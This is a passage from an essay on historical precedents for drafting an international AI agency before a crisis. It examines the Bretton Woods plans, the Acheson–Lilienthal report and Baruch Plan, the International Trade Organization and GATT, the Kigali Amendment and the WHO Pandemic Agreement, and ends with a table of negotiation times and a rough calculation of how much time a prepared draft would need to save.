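Keynes and White were officials of allied governments when they drafted their plans in 1941. Keynes could commit the British Treasury to a position, subject to ministers, and White's minister could go straight to the President. Britain also depended on American aid to survive, so it could not easily walk away from the talks. People who draft AI treaties today are mostly researchers and campaigners with no such authority, and the two governments that matter most are rivals. A draft by American and Chinese officials would be much closer to the Keynes and White plans. An agreement between Britain and Canada would be as friendly as the 1940s talks but would lack the money and power that made other countries join.

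The United States was also the dominant creditor. Other countries accepted rules because they needed dollars, and the Americans wanted rules because their money was at risk. The United States could use its computing power in the same way to get other countries to accept rules on AI. But a lender has a direct interest in supervising its borrowers, whereas the American government has so far regarded international supervision of AI as a threat to its lead. If that changed, Bretton Woods suggests that American officials would need to have helped write the plan, and that it would need to set a clear limit on American commitments.

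Planners in 1942 also knew that the war would end, though not when, and White argued that the new institutions should be running by then. That gave busy officials a reason to keep meeting for two years about problems that had not yet arisen. No one can tell officials today whether an AI crisis will come by a given date, or what kind it would be. People who want an AI agency may have to tie their work to events with fixed dates, such as summits and treaty reviews, although these put much less pressure on governments than the end of a world war did.

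The Soviet Union may be the most useful precedent for dealing with China. White wrote in his 1942 plan that excluding the country for being socialist would be an "egregious error", and the conference gave the Soviet delegation a larger quota than American officials had first planned. But members had to report their gold and currency reserves, and the Soviet delegates treated these figures like their most important military secrets. The Soviet government signed the final document but never joined. Mikesell attributes this mainly to a wider retreat from the capitalist world, so better drafting might not have helped. The Fund could manage without the Soviet Union because the country took little part in the trade and currency markets that the Fund dealt with, but an AI agency would need China. It would also need access to information there that is at least as secret as the Soviet reserve figures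 were.

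## The Acheson–Lilienthal report and the Baruch Plan: what politics did to a design

The American plan of 1946 for the international control of atomic energy was written after the bomb had been used, whereas the Keynes and White plans were ready before the peace. Work began five months after Hiroshima and took about ten weeks. James Byrnes, the US Secretary of State, appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, on 7 January 1946, and the committee sent him the result on 17 March. Acheson (1946) explained in the covering letter to the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that the committee had given most of the work to a board of five consultants, which it appointed on 23 January.

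David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government electricity producer, chaired the board. Its other members were three industrial executives and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. According to *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), the board at first expected only to list several options with their strengths and weaknesses. The members visited the bomb plants, questioned scientists and geologists, and after about a month agreed on a single plan. Their report soon became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

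The case shows how quickly capable people can write a plan after a shock, and what can happen to a good design when other people negotiate it. Because this plan came after the shock, the case can't show how much a plan written beforehand is worth.

### What existed before the report

Officials and scientists had been discussing international control for almost two years. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of these efforts written partly with AI in mind, summarises the main proposals. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt that August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open talks. In his memorandum, Bohr warned of an arms race and called for a full exchange of scientific information, but did not explain how control would work. He thought he had made a good impression on Roosevelt,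 but the meeting mainly left Roosevelt suspecting that he might be a security risk.

In September 1944 two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, told the Secretary of War that other countries could catch up with the United States within four years. They wanted scientific information to flow freely and an international organisation to carry out inspections. Bush wrote a fuller plan in November 1945. A UN agency would first spread scientific knowledge. Inspectors would then start work while countries gradually exchanged information about raw materials and factories. Finally, the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses.

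A State Department committee under Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky adapted Bush's plan in December 1945 but allowed later stages to begin before earlier ones were complete. Byrnes took this version to a conference in Moscow, where the Soviet Union agreed that the UN should create an Atomic Energy Commission to study the problem. The General Assembly created the commission in January 1946.

These proposals were ideas or outlines, the least developed kinds of plan. They gave a rough sequence of steps but did not describe an institution in enough detail for anyone to judge whether it would work. From 1944 on, the concrete proposals also relied on inspection.

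### Why inspection would not be enough

Barnard and colleagues first studied the obvious scheme, in which governments would promise not to make bombs and inspectors would check that they kept the promise. They unanimously rejected it as the main safeguard. Their technical reason was that making fuel for a power station and making explosive for a bomb involve much the same process. An inspector at a reactor that produced plutonium would have to guess what its owner meant to do with it, because the building would look the same in either case.

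Inspectors would need to cover every stage from the mine to the weapon. The consultants cited an estimate that a single plant separating uranium by gaseous diffusion would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors would have to check people as well as meters and account books, and would probably have to track where scientists and even students worked.

The consultants worried even more about the human problems. Good scientists would not want to spend their careers looking for evidence of bad faith. An agency that did no research of its own would fall behind and fail to recognise a factory built on a new principle. Foreigners asking about industrial secrets would cause resentment, in America as much as anywhere, and every awkward question would challenge a government's honesty. Countries that suspected one another would also have a reason to start their own secret work.

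All this was an argument against inspecting a nuclear industry in national hands. The consultants still considered inspection vital, and looked for a way to leave much less to inspect.

### What the Authority would own

The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed an Atomic Development Authority, a UN agency that would own and run the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry. It defined an activity as dangerous if it helped solve one of three problems in making a bomb: obtaining the raw materials, producing plutonium or uranium-235 in quantity, and turning these into a weapon. The Authority would therefore control and mine the world's uranium and thorium, and operate the refineries, separation plants and plutonium reactors. It would also do all research on atomic explosives.

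Nations and companies could do the rest, mostly under licence. They could use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors and eventually build certain power stations. The Authority would lease them "denatured" fuel, mixed with another isotope of the same element to make it hard to use in a bomb.

The fuel for these national power stations would have to come from the Authority's own reactors, which would generate about as much power as the national stations. If atomic power became a large industry, the Authority would own roughly half of it, with plants in many countries. The consultants wanted the plants and stockpiles spread out so that no country would gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its territory.

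Under this plan, if a country opened a uranium mine, nobody would have to prove that it wanted a bomb, because only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium. Licensed reactors would need little formal inspection, since the Authority's engineers would visit them anyway to give technical advice. If the Authority suspected secret work at a site it had no right to enter, the consultants suggested that it might take its evidence to the International Court, which could ask the government concerned to let the Authority in.

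### How much warning a breach would give

The consultants wanted any breach to be detected early enough for other countries to respond. A country that opened its own mine would still have to refine the ore, build reactors or separation plants and make a weapon, and the consultants thought it could not hide an effort of that size. A country that took denatured fuel from a licensed power station would have to shut down the reactor, remove the radioactive waste and the denaturing isotope from the fuel, and build a weapons plant. The consultants thought this might take two or three years and yield a small number of bombs.

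Seizing one of the Authority's plutonium plants would be much quicker, and no international guard could stop the host country's army. For protection, the report relied on placing similar plants in other countries, so that everyone could start making bombs from about the same position.

Part of this reasoning weakened within a month. Nuclear Policy 101's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan*, a set of lecture notes, reproduces a State Department press release of 9 April 1946 in which scientists corrected the impression that denaturing made fuel safe. They said that building a plant to undo it would probably take one to three years, but that a country that already had one would need only months. Nobody should therefore count on even a year's delay without good reason to think that no secret plants existed. The safety of the "safe" activities thus depended on finding hidden factories,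 a task the consultants had hoped to make small. According to Nuclear Policy 101, tests in the late 1940s also proved bomb designs that could work despite the impurities in plutonium from power stations.

The consultants expected to redraw the line between safe and dangerous work as knowledge changed, and gave the Authority a research programme partly for that reason. They said they were not writing a charter, and left open how states would govern and pay for the Authority, in what order the United States would hand over its plants, and when it would stop making bombs. They said little about what other countries should do after a warning. Bernard Baruch filled in several of these gaps.

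### Baruch's version and Gromyko's reply

On 18 March, the day after the committee sent in its report, President Truman named Baruch to represent the United States on the UN Commission. Baruch was a 75-year-old financier who had advised presidents of both parties. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for a US House committee, describes the appointment as a way to reassure Congress. The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm him without a hearing once Baruch stated in writing that there would be no disclosures without safeguards and no agreement without Congress's consent.

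Baruch was annoyed that the State Department had published the report, because he did not want to be a "messenger boy" for it. He chose most of his advisers from banking. He asked Acheson's committee and the consultants to stay on, but they declined, partly to keep their freedom to criticise him. White, by contrast, had taken his own plan from the first outline to the Bretton Woods conference. The consultants had believed that anyone who studied the problem as closely as they had would reach a similar conclusion, but Baruch and his advisers had not studied it that closely.

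Baruch presented his plan on 14 June 1946. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, made a counter-proposal five days later. The three designs compare as follows:

| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and plants | The Authority owns or leases the raw materials and runs all dangerous activities | The Authority owns or manages activities that could threaten security; private industry keeps more of the mining and refining | States keep them |
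| Inspection | Mostly surveys for raw materials, with visits to licensed reactors | The Authority licenses and inspects what it does not own | A committee would study how to check compliance |
| Punishment | Left to other states once they had been warned | Swift and certain penalties for listed violations | Each state punishes violators under its own law; a committee would study sanctions |
| Security Council veto | Not a central issue | No veto over punishment | Veto kept |
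| First steps | Control of raw materials, then a negotiated order | A survey of raw materials, including Soviet ones | A treaty banning atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Date for ending manufacture left open | Given up only once control was in place | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Secrets | Released in stages as the Authority needs them | Passed to the Authority once it exists | A committee would organise the exchange of scientific information |

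Baruch left the Authority mostly intact, although he reduced its role in mining. His main additions concerned enforcement. Each of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto its decisions, and Baruch insisted that none should be able to veto the punishment of a country that broke the agreement. As Zaidi and Dafoe read the plan, the penalties could have included an atomic attack.

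Several Americans thought this demand pointless. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, argued that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to do whatever they thought necessary, including going to war, regardless of what the Security Council decided. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann made similar criticisms. Baruch had praised the demand so strongly in public that he could not easily drop it.

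Gromyko's proposal called for the bombs to be destroyed before anyone had settled what the controls would be, whereas the Americans wanted working controls before they gave up any bombs. Wu quotes a historian who considered the proposal hardly a plan at all and thought its language on control was deliberately vague. Historians cited by Zaidi and Dafoe say Soviet leaders did not expect the United States to accept it, but wanted the propaganda benefit and perhaps some information about the American programme.

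### The talks, 1946 to 1949

In July 1946 Gromyko told the Commission that the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals as a whole or in part. The Commission then turned to a question that looked easier, whether control was technically feasible. Its scientific committee reported in the autumn that it had found no technical reason to think effective control impossible. The Soviet member called the findings hypothetical because they rested on the limited information the United States had released.

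At the end of December, the Commission voted ten to none to approve a report to the Security Council based largely on the American proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Commission could recommend a treaty but could not make the Soviet Union sign one, so the abstentions had the effect of a veto. Baruch and his staff then resigned.

The talks continued for almost three more years, mainly because, as one writer quoted by Wu put it, "world opinion would not let them stop". The Soviet Union voted against the Commission's second report in September 1947, and the third report, in May 1948, recorded a stalemate. The Soviet Union vetoed the reports in the Security Council that summer, and in the autumn the General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan in a non-binding vote of 40 to 6. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the UN suspended the talks that November.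 Zaidi and Dafoe put the number of bombs at fewer than 20 in 1947, more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

### Did Baruch spoil it?

One explanation of the failure is that Baruch turned a generous plan into one that the Soviet Union was bound to refuse. Summerscales (2026) writes in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that Soviet officials were cautiously interested in the Acheson–Lilienthal report but immediately rejected Baruch's version. Oppenheimer later called that version a negotiating position rather than a basis for agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe cite the historian Shane Maddock for the minority view that Baruch designed it as a propaganda ploy. The motives they list themselves include vanity, caution in case the Soviet Union cheated, and a wish to protect private industry.

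Wallace's strongest criticism was of the order of the steps. The Soviet Union, he wrote, had only two cards to play: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch wanted it to show both before the United States had given up anything. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could take the information and then abandon the process.

Much of that imbalance was already in the original report. Barnard and colleagues wanted the Authority to begin with raw materials, so geologists would have entered the Soviet Union early. They also reassured American readers that if the plan broke down during the transition, the plants would still be on American soil. But they left more of the schedule to negotiation, which might have given the Soviet Union something to bargain over.

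The later talks also count against blaming Baruch. After he resigned, the Soviet Union proposed twelve amendments, some of which raised questions about parts of the plan that came from the consultants' design. One of Wu's examples is whether the Authority should be allowed to do research on atomic weapons, which Barnard and colleagues had considered essential. If Baruch's additions had been the real obstacle, the two sides should have come closer on the rest of the plan, but they hardly did.

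Baruch also had a reason to be strict, since the Senate would have had to approve a treaty. A softer negotiator might have reached a better agreement at the United Nations, only for the Senate to reject it. To that extent, his changes were a sign of American reluctance rather than a separate cause of the failure.

### Soviet determination and American reluctance

Stalin wanted a bomb, and a clause about licensing was unlikely to stop him. The Soviet Union resumed nuclear research in 1944 and sped up its programme after Hiroshima. When the US government published a general account of how it made the bomb, the Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. One historian cited by Zaidi and Dafoe estimates that the Soviet programme cost more than the American one, although the country was far poorer and recovering from the war.

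Soviet leaders also had reasons to keep foreigners out that had little to do with bombs. Wu quotes the historian Adam Ulam, who argues that the regime feared above all that outsiders would see how weak the country was after the war. Geologists and engineers from an international agency would have seen much of that weakness.

Historians still know less about Soviet decisions than American ones, as Zaidi and Dafoe point out. Soviet determination was also partly a reaction to the American monopoly, so we cannot infer from it what Stalin would have done if the United States had offered to give up its bombs early. But given that determination, it is hard to believe that any American draft could have won him over through good design.

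American leaders had several reasons to keep their lead. The US Army had discharged nearly seven million people by April 1946, and the bomb seemed to make up for the missing troops if the Soviet Union invaded Western Europe. Some officials also hoped it would give them influence in negotiations. Many thought they had plenty of time, and people in Washington joked that the Soviets couldn't deliver a bomb in a suitcase because they didn't know how to make a suitcase. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American project, thought the Soviet Union would probably need twenty years to build a bomb, though Bush and Conant had estimated three or four.

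Groves shows how little formal support can mean. He sat on Acheson's committee and signed its letter, which praised the consultants' report as the most constructive analysis the committee had seen. Yet he believed that the United States could give up the bomb only if governments first outlawed war in a way they could enforce, and he did not expect that to happen. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had for international control and was negotiating for propaganda. In August, while the talks continued, Truman signed a law that forbade sharing information about the industrial use of atomic energy with other countries until Congress declared that effective safeguards existed.

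The argument over that law also took up the time of people who might have defended the original plan. The historian Barton Bernstein, quoted by Zaidi and Dafoe, found that in 1946 American scientists put far more effort into securing civilian control of atomic energy at home than into analysing plans for international control.

Zaidi and Dafoe see a deeper problem than the two governments' motives, one that better diplomacy would not have removed. Controls open enough to reassure the United States would have exposed the Soviet Union to what it considered serious danger. Any sequence of steps would also have favoured one side for a while, and neither trusted the other during that time. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning it had more than enough causes.

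This verdict is convincing, and it makes Baruch's changes the least important of the three explanations. They probably made the refusal quicker and gave the Soviet Union a good public reason for it, but either Soviet determination or American reluctance would probably have been enough to defeat the original report. If so, we can learn little from the case about how much a better plan can do where governments are less hostile, because here even a perfect plan would have failed.

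### Whether an earlier plan could have succeeded

The best argument for an earlier plan is that relations between the United States and the Soviet Union got much worse while the Americans were writing theirs. In December 1945 Byrnes was in a cooperative mood and Stalin agreed to a UN commission. In February and March 1946 the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, the diplomat George Kennan warned of Soviet hostility in his "Long Telegram" from Moscow, the Soviet Union missed a deadline to withdraw from Iran, and Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech. The consultants finished their report during these months. If they had done the same work in the autumn of 1945, Byrnes could have taken a detailed design to Moscow instead of an outline.

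A draft in the autumn would still have required Stalin to admit foreign engineers and Truman to give up his monopoly. Truman had avoided telling Stalin clearly about the bomb at the Potsdam conference in July. Starting in 1944, as Bohr wished, might have reduced Soviet suspicion, since Stalin would have heard of the bomb from his allies and not only from his spies. But Churchill and Roosevelt had both refused. Roosevelt might not have done better than Truman had he lived, since the historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko think Truman began his presidency more willing to cooperate with the Soviet Union than Roosevelt had been at the end of his.

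Secrecy was another obstacle, because before August 1945 only people inside the project knew enough to write a detailed plan, and they could not publish it or discuss it with Soviet officials. Their technical assumptions would probably also have been worse than those made in 1946. Even then, with full access to the plants, the consultants overestimated how well denaturing would work and thought uranium was scarcer than it was.

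Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that international control of atomic energy would have needed radically different circumstances. An earlier plan would have improved the chances a little at most. It might have helped more by making the Americans decide, before negotiating with the Soviet Union, what they were prepared to give up. Oppenheimer did complain afterwards that his government preached openness while guarding its secrets.

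### From the Authority to the IAEA

The plan still had some influence. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, under which the United States would share some nuclear knowledge with countries that promised not to make weapons. He also suggested an international agency to handle nuclear materials for peaceful use. Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957, eleven years after Baruch's speech. The Soviet Union had dismissed Atoms for Peace as propaganda but became a member.

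Summerscales describes the IAEA as a weaker version of the Authority. The agency regulates and oversees nuclear activity but does not own the world's uranium or run its reactors. By the 1950s geologists had found that uranium was much more common than the consultants had believed, so a monopoly of the mines would no longer have worked even if governments had wanted one.

Some of the consultants' ideas survived in the IAEA. Like the Authority, it was meant both to promote peaceful atomic energy and to guard against its misuse. Later schemes to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have concentrated on materials rather than knowledge, as the 1946 plans did. Eisenhower's advisers may not have taken these ideas from the Acheson–Lilienthal report, since anyone regulating reactors would have had to think about fuel.

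However, the IAEA's main method, in which international inspectors check plants that nations own, is close to what the consultants rejected. Governments made this acceptable by asking for much less. The agency survived and grew, but it did not take away anyone's existing bombs, and the arms race continued. Summerscales also names India and Pakistan among the countries that received help with peaceful nuclear work and later built weapons, which is roughly what the consultants feared.

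This is better evidence for building an institution first than for drafting a complete plan first. A limited agency that both superpowers could tolerate lasted, while the complete design failed. But Eisenhower did not propose the agency until seven years after the 1946 vote, and founding it took almost four more, by which time the danger the consultants had tried to prevent already existed.

The dispute over inspection also eased because satellites, earthquake sensors and air sampling gradually let countries observe much of one another's nuclear activity from outside. Baruch and Gromyko had none of these methods available, so they had to argue about letting foreign inspectors in.

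### Uranium and computing power

The 1946 plan may be a more instructive precedent for an "IAEA for AI" than the 1957 agency that supporters of the idea usually cite. The five consultants wrote a detailed design in less than eight weeks, and it set the terms of the UN talks for three years. This weakens the claim that governments could not design an institution after a shock. But the consultants had unusual advantages, because Oppenheimer already knew the technology and the government opened its secret plants to them. A team designing controls on AI would depend on companies for much of its technical knowledge, and would need either their cooperation or a legal right to the information.

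The consultants also finished quickly because they left out many of the hardest political questions. The "zero draft" that Wilkinson and colleagues propose for AI would leave them out too. The events of 1946 suggest that a negotiator who did not write the draft may then fill the gaps to suit his own legislature. People drafting an AI charter could reduce that risk by writing two or three acceptable versions of the clauses on punishment and sequence, with reasons for each. A president could still ignore these versions, but it would be easier to see what he had changed.

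The report's idea of banning an observable act instead of a bad intention carries over well to AI. A treaty could forbid anyone to train a model with more than a set amount of computation without a license from an agency. Inspectors would not have to judge what a laboratory planned to do with the model, just as the Authority would not have had to ask why somebody was mining uranium.

The comparison is weaker on the materials. In 1946 uranium had few commercial uses, so the Authority could have taken over an industry that barely existed. The chips that train advanced AI already have many ordinary uses, and private firms own most of them. Zaidi and Dafoe add that AI research is more open and international than the early atomic projects were, that its dangers are less visible than a destroyed city, and that countries would find it harder to check one another's work. They also note that additional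 nuclear weapons add less to a country's security once it is certain it can strike back, and that no comparable point is apparent for AI. If there is none, a government that is ahead in AI may be even less willing to give up its lead than Truman's was.

The American government now leads in computing power, as it once led in bombs, and its main rival guards its laboratories closely. Better drafting does not solve that problem. Research on how to check compliance without opening laboratories or revealing model weights might help more, because each side would have to expose less. The nuclear powers waited a long time for such tools, but work on them for AI can begin before there is a treaty.

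## How long the opening lasts

In 1946, five consultants wrote a plan for controlling atomic energy in less than eight weeks, and governments then argued about it for more than three years. The case for drafting early assumes that writing sometimes takes up a much larger share of the time, so that governments lose their chance while diplomats are still drafting. Wilkinson and colleagues call these openings time-limited but don't say how long they last.

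Three agreements help to show what takes up the time. The planners of the International Trade Organization had a draft text early, the sponsors of the Kigali Amendment had one but waited seven years for agreement, and the negotiators of the WHO Pandemic Agreement began without one.

### The trade organisation that Congress never approved

British and American officials planned a trade organisation alongside the International Monetary Fund. James Meade, an economist in the British government, proposed a commercial union in 1942, and the two governments discussed both trade and money in Washington in the autumn of 1943. A joint statement on money was ready by April 1944, but work on trade stalled because British ministers disagreed about protecting farmers and about giving up the tariff preferences that countries of the Empire granted one another. The United States published trade proposals,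 with British support, only in December 1945, and a full draft charter in September 1946.

Conferences in London, New York, Geneva and Havana followed. Fifty-three countries signed the final act of the Havana conference on 24 March 1948. The charter of the proposed International Trade Organization had 106 articles and covered employment, cartels, commodity agreements and foreign investment as well as tariffs. Truman sent it to Congress in April 1949. A House committee held hearings a year later, but neither chamber voted, and in December 1950 the State Department announced that the President would not ask Congress again to approve it. Most other governments had been waiting for the United States, so the organisation was never created.

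Protectionists disliked the Havana Charter. Many supporters of free trade disliked it too, because it let governments restrict imports to protect their reserves, develop new industries or keep people in work. The economist William Diebold called these critics perfectionists in 1952. Poorer countries had insisted on many of the exceptions in the negotiations, so the concessions that helped win signatures abroad reduced support for the charter in the United States. Congress had also just funded the Marshall Plan, the country had recently joined NATO, and the Korean War began soon after the hearings.

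The administration also needed the charter less by then, because it already had the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). In Geneva in 1947, 23 governments negotiated tariff cuts while they worked on the charter. The American negotiators had a deadline, because the law that let the President cut tariffs without a further vote expired in June 1948. The governments therefore attached the draft charter's trade rules to the lists of tariff cuts and signed the result on 30 October 1947.

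Eight of the countries that negotiated GATT applied it provisionally from 1 January 1948. They promised to follow most of its rules only as far as their existing laws allowed, so Truman could join without asking Congress. For years afterwards, Congress put a sentence in its trade laws saying that it neither approved nor disapproved of GATT. Governments had expected the charter of the planned International Trade Organization to replace the agreement quickly, but GATT lasted until the World Trade Organization took over in 1995.

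GATT is good evidence for modular design. Its negotiators could take out the part they needed because they already had a draft charter for a whole International Trade Organization. The drawback was that the rules on cartels and employment were left out, and GATT had no proper organisation of its own. It borrowed its staff from the commission set up to prepare for the trade organisation, whose charter Congress never voted on.

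A trade charter might have done better if Congress had received it in 1945, together with the International Monetary Fund agreement. The planners had started early enough, but disagreement among British ministers and then bargaining among more than fifty governments delayed the charter. A more finished text in 1943 would have met the same objections.

### Seven years with a text on the table

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced the refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer. They don't damage it themselves, but they strongly warm the climate. In May 2009, IISD (2009) reported that Micronesia and Mauritius had proposed amending the Montreal Protocol to phase down HFCs. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) set out the proposal as a formal amendment in *Draft decisions and proposed amendments to the Montreal Protocol* (2009), a paper for that year's meeting. In November, 41 countries backed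 a declaration on phasing down HFCs, and IGSD (2009), a campaigning institute, expected an amendment the next year.

Governments adopted the Kigali Amendment on 15 October 2016. Wilkinson and colleagues credit an American-led draft with speeding up agreement, but the United States, Canada and Mexico submitted it after two island states had proposed their own. India and the European Union had also submitted drafts by 2016, so negotiators had four rival drafts and no single text ready to adopt.

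The four proposals were far apart. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–14 October 2016* (2016) describes a technical panel's comparison of what each would do in developing countries by 2050. The North American proposal would have avoided emissions there equal to about 76 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and cost the fund that helps those countries comply $3.4 billion to $5.3 billion. India's would have avoided about 26 billion tonnes and cost the fund $9.3 billion to $14.2 billion. The panel found that early limits brought the largest benefit at the lowest cost.

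For several of the seven years, governments argued only about whether to form a contact group, a working meeting where delegates negotiate details. Argentina, Brazil, India, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states opposed the amendment for much of that time, according to IGSD (2016). Some doubted substitutes would work in very hot climates, and many wanted to know who would pay. On the last night, Russia was still objecting that HFCs do not harm the ozone layer and so fell outside the treaty.

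In 2013 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed to work together on phasing down HFCs. In 2015 the 54 countries of the Africa group came out in favour, India tabled its proposal, and the parties, meeting in Dubai, agreed on a plan for negotiating an amendment in 2016. Birmpili (2018), then head of the treaty's secretariat, counts six years of discussion and one of formal negotiation in *Montreal Protocol at 30*. She credits the parties' decision to settle the practical problems before they argued about wording. They set up a legal drafting group only in October 2016, and it had a consolidated text within about a week, though having four proposals to work from must have helped.

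Negotiators spent the last days on dates and money. Developing countries had come to the July talks with six groupings for their starting dates, and they cut these to two. Most agreed to freeze their use of HFCs in 2024, while India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states had until 2028. Richer countries, which began cutting in 2019, promised enough extra money for the Protocol's existing fund. More than forty ministers attended, so negotiators could not stall by saying they had to consult their capitals.

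The existing drafts helped. The final annex lists HFCs as the North American and European drafts had proposed, with one by-product gas in a group of its own, and supporters could bring a formal proposal back each year. But the Montreal Protocol helped more, because it already had nearly every country as a member, an annual meeting, separate timetables for rich and poor countries, a fund, scientific panels and a procedure for countries that missed their targets. The sponsors would otherwise have needed to negotiate each of these, whereas delegates without the drafts would have needed to write only an annex and some schedules, which would probably have taken a few months.

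The existing treaty also helped afterwards. The amendment needed only 20 ratifications and entered into force in January 2019. According to UNEP's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), 173 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment by July 2026, and world production and consumption of HFCs had peaked in 2023. The Protocol's habit of deciding by consensus let a few opponents hold up the talks for years, but because its parties met every year, the amendment's sponsors never depended on one brief opening.

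### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020. Charles Michel, then President of the European Council, proposed a pandemic treaty that November, and governments agreed to begin talks on 1 December 2021. The negotiators' office produced a zero draft in February 2023. Governments missed their deadline of May 2024 and adopted a text on 20 May 2025, about 41 months after agreeing to negotiate.

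The pandemic agreement won enough votes only because countries put off its most contentious details, according to KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026), an American public radio report. Those details concern the Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing annex, under which countries would quickly share samples and genetic data of dangerous new pathogens and in return get access to the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies develop from them.

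Richer countries want scientists everywhere to have immediate access to the data, because Chinese scientists' publication of the coronavirus genome in January 2020 helped companies develop vaccines quickly. Poorer countries remember waiting for those vaccines while richer ones bought several times what they needed. They want guarantees before they share data, and some want to keep it in a closed database for users who sign contracts with WHO. Manufacturers that joined the system would aim to offer WHO 20 per cent of their output in a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation.

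Nine rounds of WHO talks since July 2025 had produced no agreement, according to *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, an Austrian report from news.at. In the September 2026 round, negotiators were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential, which laboratories and databases would take part, and to whom an advisory group would report. Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, an article for a group that supports the poorer countries' position, that delegations saw no reason to rush when so much was at stake.

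The ninth round of talks opened on 2 November, during an Ebola epidemic in Congo, and ended on 13 November without a final text. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement, gives the original target as May 2026 in *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026) and quotes WHO's head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, telling delegates, "The deadline is the next pandemic". Further rounds will follow in January, February and March.

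Countries cannot start ratifying the agreement until they have settled the annex (Deutschlandfunk, *Ebola-Epidemie im Kongo*, 2026), and sixty must ratify it before it takes effect. The agreement is therefore still not in force more than six years after the emergency began, and the United States has since left WHO.

A good draft written before 2020 could have saved much of the roughly 14 months that negotiators spent producing the zero draft. But they already had a model for the annex. Since 2011 WHO has run a system for influenza under which countries share virus samples and manufacturers promise a share of their products. Governments took four years to agree on it after Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples. The system gave negotiators an example to work from, but richer and poorer countries still wanted different things from a much larger one.

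### How long agreements have taken

The table counts calendar months from the shock to a text that governments had agreed, whether or not it ever took effect.

| Agreement | Counted from | Text agreed | Months | What existed at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN force for Suez | Israeli attack, October 1956 | November 1956 | Less than 1 | The UN secretariat |
| Security Council Resolution 1373 | Attacks of September 2001 | September 2001 | Less than 1 | A negotiated treaty on terrorist financing |
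| Nuclear accident conventions | Chernobyl, April 1986 | September 1986 | 5 | The International Atomic Energy Agency |
| Financial Stability Board | Collapse of Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | April 2009 | 7 | The Financial Stability Forum |
| US Department of Homeland Security (national law) | Attacks of September 2001 | November 2002 | 14 | Existing agencies |
| US Oil Pollution Act (national law) | *Exxon Valdez*, March 1989 | August 1990 | 17 | Fourteen years of argument in Congress |
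| Montreal Protocol | Discovery of the ozone hole, May 1985 | September 1987 | 28 | A framework treaty without limits |
| International Monetary Fund | Outbreak of war, September 1939 | July 1944 | 58 | No plan |
| Pandemic Agreement | Emergency declared, January 2020 | May 2025, without its annex | 64 | WHO and its influenza system |
| Kigali Amendment | First proposal, May 2009 (no shock) | October 2016 | 89 | A draft and the Montreal Protocol |
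| GATT | Outbreak of war, September 1939 | October 1947 | 97 | No plan |
| International Trade Organization | Outbreak of war, September 1939 | March 1948 | 102, never in force | No plan |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | Hiroshima, August 1945 | October 1956 | 134 | Outlines only |
| Atomic Development Authority | Hiroshima, August 1945 | Never | Talks suspended after 51 | Outlines only |

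The wartime figures depend on which event counts as the shock. If it is the end of the war in September 1945, governments agreed on the Fund 14 months before the shock and on the trade charter 30 months after it. The table also includes agreements that differ greatly in difficulty. A resolution that fifteen governments can pass in an afternoon is much easier to finish than a treaty on world trade, so the fast cases do not show that the slow ones could have gone faster.

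Still, in all four international cases that took less than a year, governments acted through a body that already existed and asked for little that national parliaments had to settle first. In most of the slow cases, governments had to divide large costs or benefits among many countries.

Resolution 1373 is the strongest evidence in the table that having a text ready helps. Governments had finished a treaty against the financing of terrorism in 1999, but too few had ratified it for it to be in force. The Security Council copied several of the treaty's main obligations into the resolution, which helps explain how it could act so quickly. The Council also needed its power to bind every UN member without waiting for ratification.

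### What a draft would have to save

Suppose that governments stay willing to make concessions for 12 months after a shock, and that talks from scratch take 41 months, as the pandemic talks did. A draft must then save 29 months, or about 70 per cent of the time, for governments to finish while they are still willing. That assumes they start talking on the day of the shock. In general the saving has to be at least

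41 + *m* − *A*,

where *m* is the number of months before talks begin and *A* is how long attention lasts. After COVID-19, *m* was about 22. With *A* at 12, the required saving is 51 months, more than the whole negotiation. Even a text that everyone signed at the first meeting would have come ten months too late.

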